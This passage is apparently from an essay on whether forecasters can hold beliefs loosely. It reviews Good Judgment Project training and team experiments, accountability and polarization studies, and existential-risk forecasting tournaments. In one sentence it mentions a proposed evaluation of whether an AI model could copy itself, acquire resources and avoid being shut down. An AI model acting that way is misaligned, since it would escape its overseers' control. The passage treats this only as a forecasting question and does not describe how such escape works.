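In two kinds of experiment, GJP randomly assigned people to teams and gave a random half of them training. Scientific American reports that the trained people then updated more often, in smaller steps, and forecast better. Horowitz and colleagues' study of the cutoff comes close to a third experiment. All three changed people's circumstances or skills, and none changed only how attached they were to their beliefs.

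To separate effort from disposition, researchers could send a random half of forecasters regular reminders to review their old forecasts. If effort is what matters, the reminders should help everyone. If attachment to their beliefs is the obstacle, the people who score highest on it should re-enter the same number and gain nothing.

Researchers could also use the cutoff to test whether success makes people less attached to their beliefs. GJP gave its questionnaires before each season, so they could compare the later answers of people who had just made the top 2% with those of people who had just missed it. A jump in open-mindedness at the cutoff would mean that at least part of superforecasters' outlook came from winning, or from the people it brought them together with. To test the effect of the setting, researchers could ask some people to defend their forecasts publicly under their own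 names and let others forecast in private.

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later review of the field, recommends also considering abilities, thinking styles, circumstances and motivation when searching for skilled forecasters. The best predictors it lists are things people do, such as updating often in small steps, using fine-grained probabilities, giving logically consistent answers and predicting what other forecasters will say.

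## Can ordinary forecasters learn to hold beliefs this way?

Ordinary forecasters can learn to predict better. In the Good Judgment Project (GJP), about an hour of training measurably improved their accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the training made anyone less attached to their beliefs. GJP scored people's probabilities, and a person can follow a better procedure while staying just as attached to their opinions.

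### The training experiments

In the first season, GJP randomly divided the volunteers who gave probabilities into nine groups of about 177. Three groups got no training, three got scenario training and three got probability training. In each set of three, forecasters in one group worked alone, those in another worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and those in the third worked in teams.

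Mellers and colleagues report that scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and avoid errors such as giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from similar past cases, average the estimates of models, polls and expert panels, and guard against overconfidence and confirmation bias. Each course took about 45 minutes and included comprehension questions, and volunteers could reread the material throughout the season.

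GJP merged the two courses for the second season. It also randomly split the people who had taken scenario training between the trained and untrained groups, so some "untrained" forecasters had already taken a course. That would make training look less useful than it was.

These are GJP's results for people who answered more than 30 questions in a season. The first row compares probability training with no training.

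| Season | Untrained (Brier score) | Trained (Brier score) | Improvement | Gap on the standardized scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.07 |

Training helped in all four seasons. If scores followed a bell curve, the typical trained forecaster did better than about 73% of untrained ones in the second season and about 61% in the fourth. In a regression by Atanasov and colleagues, training made about as much difference as an extra 1.5 standard deviations of fluid intelligence.

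Kokotajlo raises the possibility that training only made people take the task more seriously. But in the fourth season, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and untrained ones 4.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Trained people made more forecasts on each question, but training still predicted better scores when Mellers and colleagues held constant the number of forecasts per question and the date of the first one.

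Months of practice and seeing their own scores did not make untrained forecasters visibly more accurate. In the second season, untrained people who had already taken part for a year averaged 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third season, the returning forecasters did slightly worse than the newcomers (0.36 against 0.33). The comparison is imperfect, because people chose whether to return and the third season's newcomers included forecasters from rival research teams.

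### What the checklist taught

GJP summed up its first probability course in the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. Before the third season it revised the list after watching its best forecasters, and called the new version CHAMPS KNOW. Several new entries concern how forecasters treat their own opinions. They were to update a forecast when appropriate ("adjust"), go back over finished forecasts ("post-mortem") and take account of rival views ("other perspectives").

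In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick a box for each principle they had used in explaining a forecast. The table gives the number of explanations for each box and their average score, where lower is better:

| Principle | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate | 1,239 | 0.44 |
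| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| Select the right level of effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives should inform forecasts | 531 | 0.63 |
| Wildcards, accidents and black swans | 400 | 0.40 |
| No box ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |

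Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better forecasts. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed also thought comparison classes were perhaps the most important part of the course. "Adjust" had no detectable relationship with accuracy, and "post-mortem" and "other perspectives" were associated with significantly worse forecasts.

These results do not show that looking back at mistakes is harmful. People usually do a post-mortem after a bad forecast, so the bad score probably came first. Similarly, forecasters may consult other perspectives mainly when a question baffles them. The boxes forecasters ticked are also a poor record of how they reasoned, as the comparison with their written rationales showed.

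The timing of the gains is another reason to doubt that the new entries mattered much. Training improved scores by 10% and 12% in the two seasons before GJP added them, and by 6% and 7% in the two seasons after. The new entries may not have made the course worse, since questions and volunteers changed from year to year and the earlier courses already covered updating and confirmation bias in some form. But there is no sign that teaching people to reconsider their opinions added any benefit beyond teaching them to start from past cases.

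### How training changed updating

Across the four seasons, trained people who worked alone made 2.2 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained people. Atanasov and colleagues report this as a 15% increase, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.075). The trained group's revisions were also about 12% smaller, averaging 19 points instead of 22 (p = 0.012).

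The researchers then estimated how much of training's benefit came through each habit. Training reduced step size by 0.22 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of step size went with a score 0.13 worse. Multiplying the two gives 0.029, which is 29% of training's total effect of 0.10. The same method gives about 17% for update frequency. The 95% intervals are wide, at 9% to 55% for step size and −2% to 35% for frequency, so the frequency share could be zero. Re-entering an old number, the habit that looks most like clinging to a belief, accounted for less than 1%.

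GJP randomly assigned the training but not the habits, so we can't conclude from the 29% figure that smaller steps improved anyone's accuracy. Its lessons never recommended small steps, and the earlier simulation suggests that doing so would have backfired.

Atanasov and colleagues suggest three ways the lessons could have led to smaller steps. First, a person who starts from a historical rate gives less weight to each piece of news. The researchers compare two models that FiveThirtyEight published for the 2016 US presidential election. Forecasts from the model that combined polls with economic indicators changed less than those from the model that used polls alone. Second, training may have led people to read more and so notice weaker signals, but the study's data did not support this, because people who took small steps did not consume more news than others. Third, the lessons taught people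 to average several sources, which reduces the influence of any one.

The first explanation fits the timing of the benefit. In both seasons that Mellers and colleagues studied, among people working alone, those with probability training scored 0.04 better than untrained people in the first week of a question and only 0.02 better in the last. The training seems to have improved how people formed an opinion more than how they gave one up. These differences are small, though, and in the second season the overall benefit of training was statistically significant only in the middle weeks.

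Training reduced overconfidence, where the harm from GJP volunteers' failure to revise their forecasts was most visible. When people gave a 100% forecast in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attributed this to a lack of updating. Someone who says 100% and is right 70% of the time can expect a Brier score of 0.60, while saying 70% would improve it to 0.42.

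### Did training change people's outlook?

Neither Mellers and colleagues nor Atanasov and colleagues reports whether training changed scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Researchers could test this with GJP's data by comparing the later questionnaire answers of trained and untrained people who came back for another season. About 150 people from each group returned for the second season and answered enough questions. With groups of that size, a study would usually detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation, or 0.2 points on the seven-point scale.

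Even without that test, a change in AOT is unlikely to explain the gains. In the first two seasons, an extra standard deviation of AOT (0.6 points) was associated with a standardized forecasting score only about 0.03 better. Training improved forecasting scores by 0.12 in the first season. To achieve this through AOT alone, training would have had to raise AOT by four standard deviations, or 2.4 points, but the average volunteer already scored 5.91 out of 7, leaving room for only 1.09. Even the smallest gain, 0.07 in the fourth season, would have required an increase of 1.4 points. Allowing for the questionnaire's unreliability lowers the required increases, but they remain implausible.

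People also did not need to be open-minded already to benefit from training. In all four seasons, GJP's researchers found no significant extra benefit from the lessons for volunteers with high AOT scores. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to train ordinary employees, but even the least open-minded volunteers in the early seasons gave neutral answers overall to the AOT questions, so GJP never tested its course on people who reject the idea of changing their minds.

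### Considering the opposite

Psychologists had been trying to correct biased thinking for decades before GJP. Telling people about a bias was the easiest method and usually the least effective, and training against confirmation bias had mixed results at best. People notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot, so a lecture on bias may make them think of other people's errors instead of their own.

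Instructions that give people something specific to do have worked better. In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people answered general-knowledge questions and said how sure they were. Their confidence matched their accuracy better when they first wrote down reasons why their answer might be wrong. Writing down reasons supporting their answer did not help.

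Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar instruction in 1984 on students with strong views on the death penalty. The students read two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. Students typically find fault with the study they dislike and become more convinced of their own view, and asking them to be fair and unbiased did not prevent this. The researchers told another group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and that group's views did not become more extreme.

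The second instruction probably worked because it gave students a procedure instead of an aim. Nearly everyone already believes they are being fair, but imagining the opposite result forces people to notice that their standards change with the result. It also tests for attachment, much like asking whether you would want as much evidence if the belief were someone else's. But the students could follow the instruction without becoming less attached to their opinions, and might have stopped once nobody reminded them.

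Most early studies taught students short lessons in a single session, so they provide little evidence of how long the benefits last. A 2015 study led by Carey Morewedge followed people for longer, after they either watched a training video or played a computer game that gave feedback on several biases, including confirmation bias. The game reduced their biases by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two to three months later. The video's effect was smaller, at about 19%, but did not fade. The tests covered the same biases as the training, a much narrower target than forecasting a season of world events.

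The benefits of GJP's training lasted unusually long, with Mellers and colleagues finding them throughout seasons of eight to ten months. However, volunteers could reread the lessons and practised on dozens of questions, advantages that a person who takes an online course and then returns to an ordinary job does not have.

Forecasters can also assign people to find arguments against whatever most of the group believes. Kokotajlo's superforecaster told him that appointing such a "red team" had become common on superforecasters' forums. This spares each member from having to attack their own view. A red team may work less well than real disagreement, because experiments cited by Tschoegl and Armstrong found that sincere dissenters provoke more thought than people playing a part.

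### Teams

Working in a team improved accuracy more than training did. Teams had up to 25 members in the first season and up to 15 in the second, and members shared news, forecasts and criticism on a website. Team members also took extra lessons in demanding good evidence, explaining their forecasts and criticising others constructively, so GJP's comparison measures the combined effect of teamwork and these lessons.

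The size of the benefit from working together depends on the measure. Tetlock and colleagues credit teams and prediction markets with an improvement of roughly 10% over people working alone, while Kokotajlo quotes a figure of 23% for teams from *Superforecasting*. The benefit of teams also grew the longer a question was open. In the first season, untrained team members scored better than untrained people working alone by only 0.02 in a question's first week, but by 0.09 in its last. In the second season, the gap was 0.08 in the first week and 0.10 in the last.

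If teammates help people revise their forecasts, we should expect teams' lead over people working alone to grow. Teammates might bring news a forecaster has missed, or point out that he is explaining away the news he has. Team members entered slightly more forecasts per question than people working alone (1.5 against 1.3 in the first season), but teamwork still predicted accuracy when Mellers and colleagues held this number constant, so the team members' extra accuracy came mostly from something other than revising more often.

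Forecasters who worked alone but saw other people's forecasts were more accurate than those who saw nothing and less accurate than team members. Learning that others disagree is therefore useful in itself, and being able to discuss the disagreement is better still. Within teams, people who wrote more comments also forecast better, with correlations of −0.19 and −0.22 between commenting and Brier score in the two seasons. However, keen forecasters may simply write more, so the comments themselves may have done little to improve accuracy.

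In the second season, the probability course added little for people already in teams. Trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week (0.40 against 0.38, where lower is better), better in the middle weeks (0.28 against 0.32), and the same in the last week (0.16). Perhaps teammates passed on much of what the course taught, or the extra lessons for teams overlapped with it. Volunteers with neither training nor a team made much worse forecasts than everyone else.

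GJP's scores cannot show whether people who moved towards their team's view were learning from a good argument or giving in to pressure. The difference would matter in an organisation where the group is often wrong and the boss speaks first.

### Answering for reasoning or for results

Organisations can hold people accountable for their process (how well they reasoned) or their outcomes (whether they turned out to be right). Much laboratory research suggests that judging people on outcomes makes them defensive. A manager who expects blame if a project fails has a motive to cling to the belief that it will succeed and to spend more money on it.

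GJP found the reverse in a ten-month experiment with more than a thousand randomly assigned forecasters. Those held accountable for outcomes became more accurate than those held accountable for process, and the gap widened over time. Those held accountable for process shared more useful knowledge with others. This agrees with the earlier finding that forecasters who knew GJP would judge their rationales wrote much more but forecast only slightly better.

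The task may explain why these results differ from those in the laboratory. A manager usually can't undo the decision on which others will judge him, whereas GJP's forecasters could improve their results by abandoning a bad forecast the same day. Each question also had little effect on their overall score. Outcome accountability probably encourages people to let go of their beliefs only when they can still change their answer and when one failure does them little harm.

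### Do tournaments loosen political convictions?

Tetlock and his colleagues have long hoped that forecasting tournaments would change people's outlook as well as their scores. They argue that partisans who have to give probabilities will make more cautious claims, because they know that events may soon prove them wrong. Someone who keeps losing must either admit mistakes or explain why the contest doesn't matter, and each new round makes the excuses harder to believe. *Tetlock on the power of precise predictions to counter political polarization* quotes a newspaper article, co-written by Tetlock, predicting that a public tournament between rival camps would bring the camps closer together. Its writers were sponsoring such a tournament on the Iran nuclear deal at the time.

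Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes tested the idea in a paper published in 2019. According to its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), tournaments in theory reward people for flexible updating, so opponents' views should converge in response to facts. Their tournament ran for two years and asked about US events, about which American volunteers are more likely to have strong feelings.

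According to a summary from Good Judgment, people who actively took part in forecasting had less polarized policy preferences than non-forecasters and described their own politics as more moderate. There was also evidence that they saw their opponents as more moderate, and someone who thinks the other side is reasonable has less reason to treat a concession as a defeat. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, presents the research as evidence that regular forecasting may improve a person's character.

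The finding would be stronger evidence if the two groups differed only in forecasting experience. People who keep predicting for two years may have been more moderate from the start. Random assignment solves this problem only if people stay in the tournament, because fierce partisans may get bored or annoyed with a contest that gives them no credit for loyalty and drop out, leaving the moderates. Good Judgment also sells forecasting training, so it has an interest in this conclusion. And a person can become more moderate without becoming less attached to their beliefs, since people can hold moderate views as stubbornly as radical ones.

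### The follow-up at Pennsylvania

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including Tetlock, then designed a larger project on the same question. According to the Templeton Foundation's grant summary, they will explore whether tournaments promote open-mindedness and intellectual humility, and which features, such as feedback or contact with opponents' views, are responsible. Participants forecast measures of human progress, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the US poverty rate and the number of conflicts between non-state groups.

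Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, analysed the first year's data from 518 ordinary people recruited online. For each subject, they saw a graph of past figures and predicted the value one, two and twenty years ahead. They then read the forecasts and reasons of five supposed teammates, whom Chen had invented by adapting real experts' answers, and could change their own numbers. Chen randomly gave each participant either a set of answers that largely agreed or a set that differed widely.

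Reading diverse views did not make people more flexible. People who read them changed 6.7% of their predictions, compared with 9.7% among those who read similar views, or about 0.6 and 0.9 changes per person out of nine chances. The statistical test treated every prediction as independent, although each person made several, so it makes the difference look more certain than it is. The result may also be sensible, since five people who agree give a clearer reason to change a prediction than five who don't. Neither group's forecasts became noticeably more accurate.

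Strong convictions probably did not cause the participants' reluctance to revise. Many predicted that next year's carbon dioxide level would be exactly 420 or 425 parts per million, which Chen attributes partly to the labels on the graph. Few people feel attached to a number they have just read off an axis. The participants were more like Clara, who forgot her forecast, than like Ben, who defended his.

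Chen also asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards liberals, moderates and conservatives from 0 to 100. Those who had read similar views gave all three groups higher average ratings than those who had read diverse views, but only the difference for conservatives was statistically significant (46.3 against 40.4, or about 0.19 standard deviations). Even that difference would not be significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

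This does not contradict the 2019 study. Everyone in Chen's data took part in the tournament and answered the questions about warmth only at the end, so nobody can tell from the data whether forecasting made them warmer or colder. The participants also gave their ratings in the same sitting or soon after, a year before they could learn whether their first predictions were right. Tetlock's theory relies on people repeatedly discovering that they were wrong, and these participants had not yet had the chance.

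In the same tournament, Liu, Clark and colleagues, in *Utilizing Correlational Analysis to Identify Traits of Successful Forecasters*, found no link between accuracy and how far people changed their estimates after reading others' reasons (correlations of 0.00 to 0.01). But so few people changed their estimates that the test had little chance of detecting a link. The researchers also expected people who gave a wide range between their lowest and highest estimates to be more accurate, because they took a wide range as a sign of openness to several outcomes. Those people were less accurate, with correlations between range and error of 0.15 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of them had no idea or did not care.

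Lau's *Does participation in forecasting tournaments PROMOTE intellectual humility?* compared 24 superforecasters with 19 subject experts from the project. The superforecasters updated more often (averaging 0.32 on Lau's measure, against 0.11 for the experts) and wrote more explanations that tried to reconcile opposing views. The experts were more likely to acknowledge that things might change. None of these differences was statistically significant. The update figures seem somewhat inconsistent, because a gap that Lau describes as large (0.86 standard deviations) should have been significant with 43 people, unless only about 15 of them supplied data for it.

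Even with a larger sample, Lau's comparison of superforecasters with experts could not show that tournaments make people humble, because the two groups differ in much more than their experience of forecasting contests. Lau proposes a better design, in which some people make predictions in a tournament and others make the same predictions on their own. To show that a tournament had weakened anyone's attachment to their beliefs, researchers would also need to give participants the kind of behavioural test that Stanovich and Toplak recommend, before the tournament and again some months after it.

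## Where does the disposition fail or cost something?

Most of GJP's questions closed within months, so volunteers who had been wrong soon saw a bad score. Forecasters don't get this correction on questions about the distant future. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that tournaments are badly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% will probably never learn whether that estimate was sensible.

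### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether superforecasters and specialists could persuade one another. It lasted from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the others were mainly experts on artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change.

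Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, describes the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts in private. They then revised them in a team of only superforecasters or only experts, again in a mixed team, and once more after seeing what other teams thought. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. Participants wrote more than five million words.

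By the end of the tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

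The two groups disagreed most about AI. Before any discussion, AI experts gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. Four months later the experts' figure had fallen to 3% and the superforecasters' to 0.38%, so the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger puts little weight on the experts' fall, which might reflect the news at the time. A commenter on the announcement notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

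Some of the debates made no progress. Karger remembers experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Three other superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and expected to enjoy crosswords more. In Baron's theory of good thinking, people should stop searching when they expect to learn nothing useful, but they may stop too early if that expectation is wrong.

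Participants who commented on the announcement had other explanations. One said that replies on the website often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

### Looking for evidence that both sides would accept

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* objected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI before and could not absorb them during a few months of discussing dozens of other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to represent each other's views fairly and to look for evidence that would settle the matter.

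The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics read essays arguing for concern, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

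This time the question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The table shows the median forecasts from both projects.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: superforecasters, extinction from AI | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Tournament: AI experts, extinction from AI | 6% | 3% |
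| Collaboration: sceptics, existential catastrophe from AI | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Collaboration: concerned, existential catastrophe from AI | 25% | 20% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, OpenAI's newly released language model, rather than to anything a sceptic had said. Among the sceptics, excluding one who corrected a typing error, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Participants revised mostly by tiny amounts and in no consistent direction. Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations don't often change sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% called it complicated.

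The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most on average. They and the researchers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, and Karger says it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, so they regard it as strong evidence. But if there is no such finding by 2030, they need to lower their estimate only to about 0.09% to be consistent. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such abilities appearing. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether the finding had been made by 2030 would, on average,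 narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Other cruxes mattered to only one side. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal new technologies or of an AI system seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing people on their own side change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it also means that each side was partly waiting for its own members to change their minds first.

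The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned 88%). They also gave similar chances of a severe outcome from AI, such as extinction or a halving of the population, over the next thousand years (30% and 40%). They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic gave 2450.

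### How the AI forecasts turned out

No one can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each group's probabilities with what happened. Three of the AI questions were about the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

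| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. One surprise, that language models improved so fast, lies behind all four results. Counted as a single surprise, they are between 2 and 4 times as likely on the experts' view of AI as on the superforecasters', which is useful evidence but far from decisive. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65, but that would be right only if the results were independent.

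Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, but superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Superforecasters' doubts about rapid change, which hurt their forecasts on AI, helped them here.

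These scores can't show whether superforecasters held on to their views about AI, because participants entered their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. ChatGPT came out a month later. Superforecasters rely on frequent revision, so their method is bound to look worse when they can't update their forecasts.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected several rounds of forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. The forecasters from Hypermind, a prediction company, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but Hypermind's forecasts were still too low. The review calls the Hypermind forecasters superforecasters, though the company is separate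 from the Good Judgment Project and may use the word more loosely.

The same pattern appears in a later period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the result fits his view, but he reports that his own forecasts were also too low.

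Superforecasters seem to have since come to expect faster AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey, begun in April 2026, that asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. On this question, at least, superforecasters had become the group expecting faster progress, although the survey does not follow individuals from 2022. Todd's results suggest that even 2028 may be too late an estimate.

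Some forecasters have also changed their minds in public. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he writes that they are now close, partly because they can solve important open problems in mathematics. He has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters, so the new view is convenient for him, but he plainly states his old view and why he dropped it.

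### Attachment, base rates or weak evidence?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that the tournament's participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their own views, since the risk of an embarrassing score was so remote. They argue that Bayesian reasoners would have changed their forecasts more. They also point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But this pattern concerns only the worried participants, so it does not explain why the superforecasters stayed where they were.

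By a rough calculation, the sceptics in the later project barely moved towards the other side's forecast. If they had reached their final number by averaging in the other side's 25%, their move from 0.10% to 0.12% would imply a weight of less than one part in a thousand. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which treats small probabilities more fairly, gives a weight of about 3%. On that scale, the concerned group's move from 25% to 20% implies a weight of about 5%, so neither side gave the other's forecast much weight.

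However, the researchers had picked people for their opinions, so the concern of the eleven people in the concerned group was not in itself evidence about AI. Sceptics were justified in changing their views only as much as that group's arguments warranted. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

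Sceptics who relied on past frequencies were using the method that had earned them their reputation. Assuming slow change was the better starting point in GJP, where most questions about a change from the status quo ended without one. It also did well in the tournament, where individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. When there was a long record to consult, the groups agreed, and both put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004%.

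Forecasters also had little evidence that could change their minds, because people who disagreed enormously about extinction made similar forecasts for the next few years. If two views give an event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the outcome should not change anyone's confidence in either view. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so the scores give little reason to revise an estimate, whether it comes from a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% or an expert who puts it at 3%.

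The estimates are also sensitive to wording. When researchers asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million, according to a reader's summary under the announcement. Superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, as an employee of the institute replied, but we can't infer much about anyone's character from a shift as small as 0.10% to 0.12%.

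Weak evidence and reliance on the past are enough to explain why forecasts of extinction did not move. They explain the record on AI progress less well, because there the evidence kept coming. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress should raise their forecasts until their errors fall on both sides, and for several years they did not raise them enough. This resembles the slight underreaction in GJP's short-range questions, but on a much larger scale.

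Superforecasters may be attached to a general belief, such as "things usually change more slowly than excited people expect", even if they aren't attached to any particular forecast. This belief has helped them win tournaments, and many of their other judgements rest on it, so it may be hard to give up. Nobody has tested this idea, and such an attachment would be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake that was corrected slowly.

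The next set of tournament questions, due in 2030, will be a better test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

### Acting on a belief you may soon drop

Holding beliefs loosely might also make it harder to act. People expect leaders to be confident, decisive and able to inspire others, and a superforecaster who gives a 62% probability and expects to revise it within days doesn't sound like one. Tetlock and Gardner devote a chapter of *Superforecasting* to this problem.

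Tetlock and Gardner's main example is Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian army in the nineteenth century and taught that no plan could be relied on after the first serious contact with the enemy. His officers learned to expect surprises and to criticise plans, including their superiors'. Orders told them what to achieve and left them to work out how. Once a commander had decided, he was supposed to act with determination and abandon the plan only for a strong reason, but also to recognise such a reason when it appeared. The German army kept this doctrine into the Second World War, and Tetlock and Gardner admit that it is uncomfortable to learn from an army that served the Nazis. Their American example is Dwight Eisenhower, who radiated confidence before the Normandy landings but had a note ready taking the blame if they failed.

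These stories show that a leader can have doubts and still be decisive, but not that such leaders do better than stubborn ones, because the chapter picks its examples from people and organisations known for their success.

The logic is sound, though, because an all-or-nothing decision can depend on a belief held with partial confidence. Suppose Anna, who cut her forecast that the ceasefire would hold from 90% to 75% after the shelling, is responsible for aid workers near the border. Evacuating them means a loss of 1 unit, and having them there when the ceasefire collapses means a loss of 8. At 90%, the expected loss from staying is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so they should stay. At 75%, it is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so she should evacuate all of them, although she still thinks the ceasefire will probably hold.

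A plan should also change less often than the forecast behind it. If bringing the workers back costs another unit, Anna shouldn't return them as soon as her forecast rises just above the point where staying looks cheaper, because another shell could reverse the decision the next day. Superforecasters could revise freely, and made about five forecasts per question. An organisation that changed its plans that often would spend most of its time carrying out the changes.

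People with very different beliefs should sometimes do the same thing. One sceptic in the AI collaboration wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. Karger, disappointed by how little the two sides had converged, wonders whether researchers should spend less time on the probabilities and more time asking what both sides would support.

### Does conviction work better?

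Conviction can improve the odds of success, but it could not do so in GJP, where nobody's forecast affected whether Assad stayed in power. The philosopher William James gave the example of a mountain climber who is more likely to leap across a gap if he believes he can. Suppose he would succeed 50% of the time if he expected a 50% chance, and 70% of the time if he expected 70%. Both beliefs are perfectly calibrated, but the second is better for him. Company founders and campaign leaders may be in a similar position, because their confidence affects how hard they and others work. This justifies some extra confidence, but not so much that they attempt the impossible.

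Confidence also attracts attention. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. An expert who wants to be on television therefore has a reason to sound like a hedgehog, Tetlock's term for someone who interprets events through one big idea.

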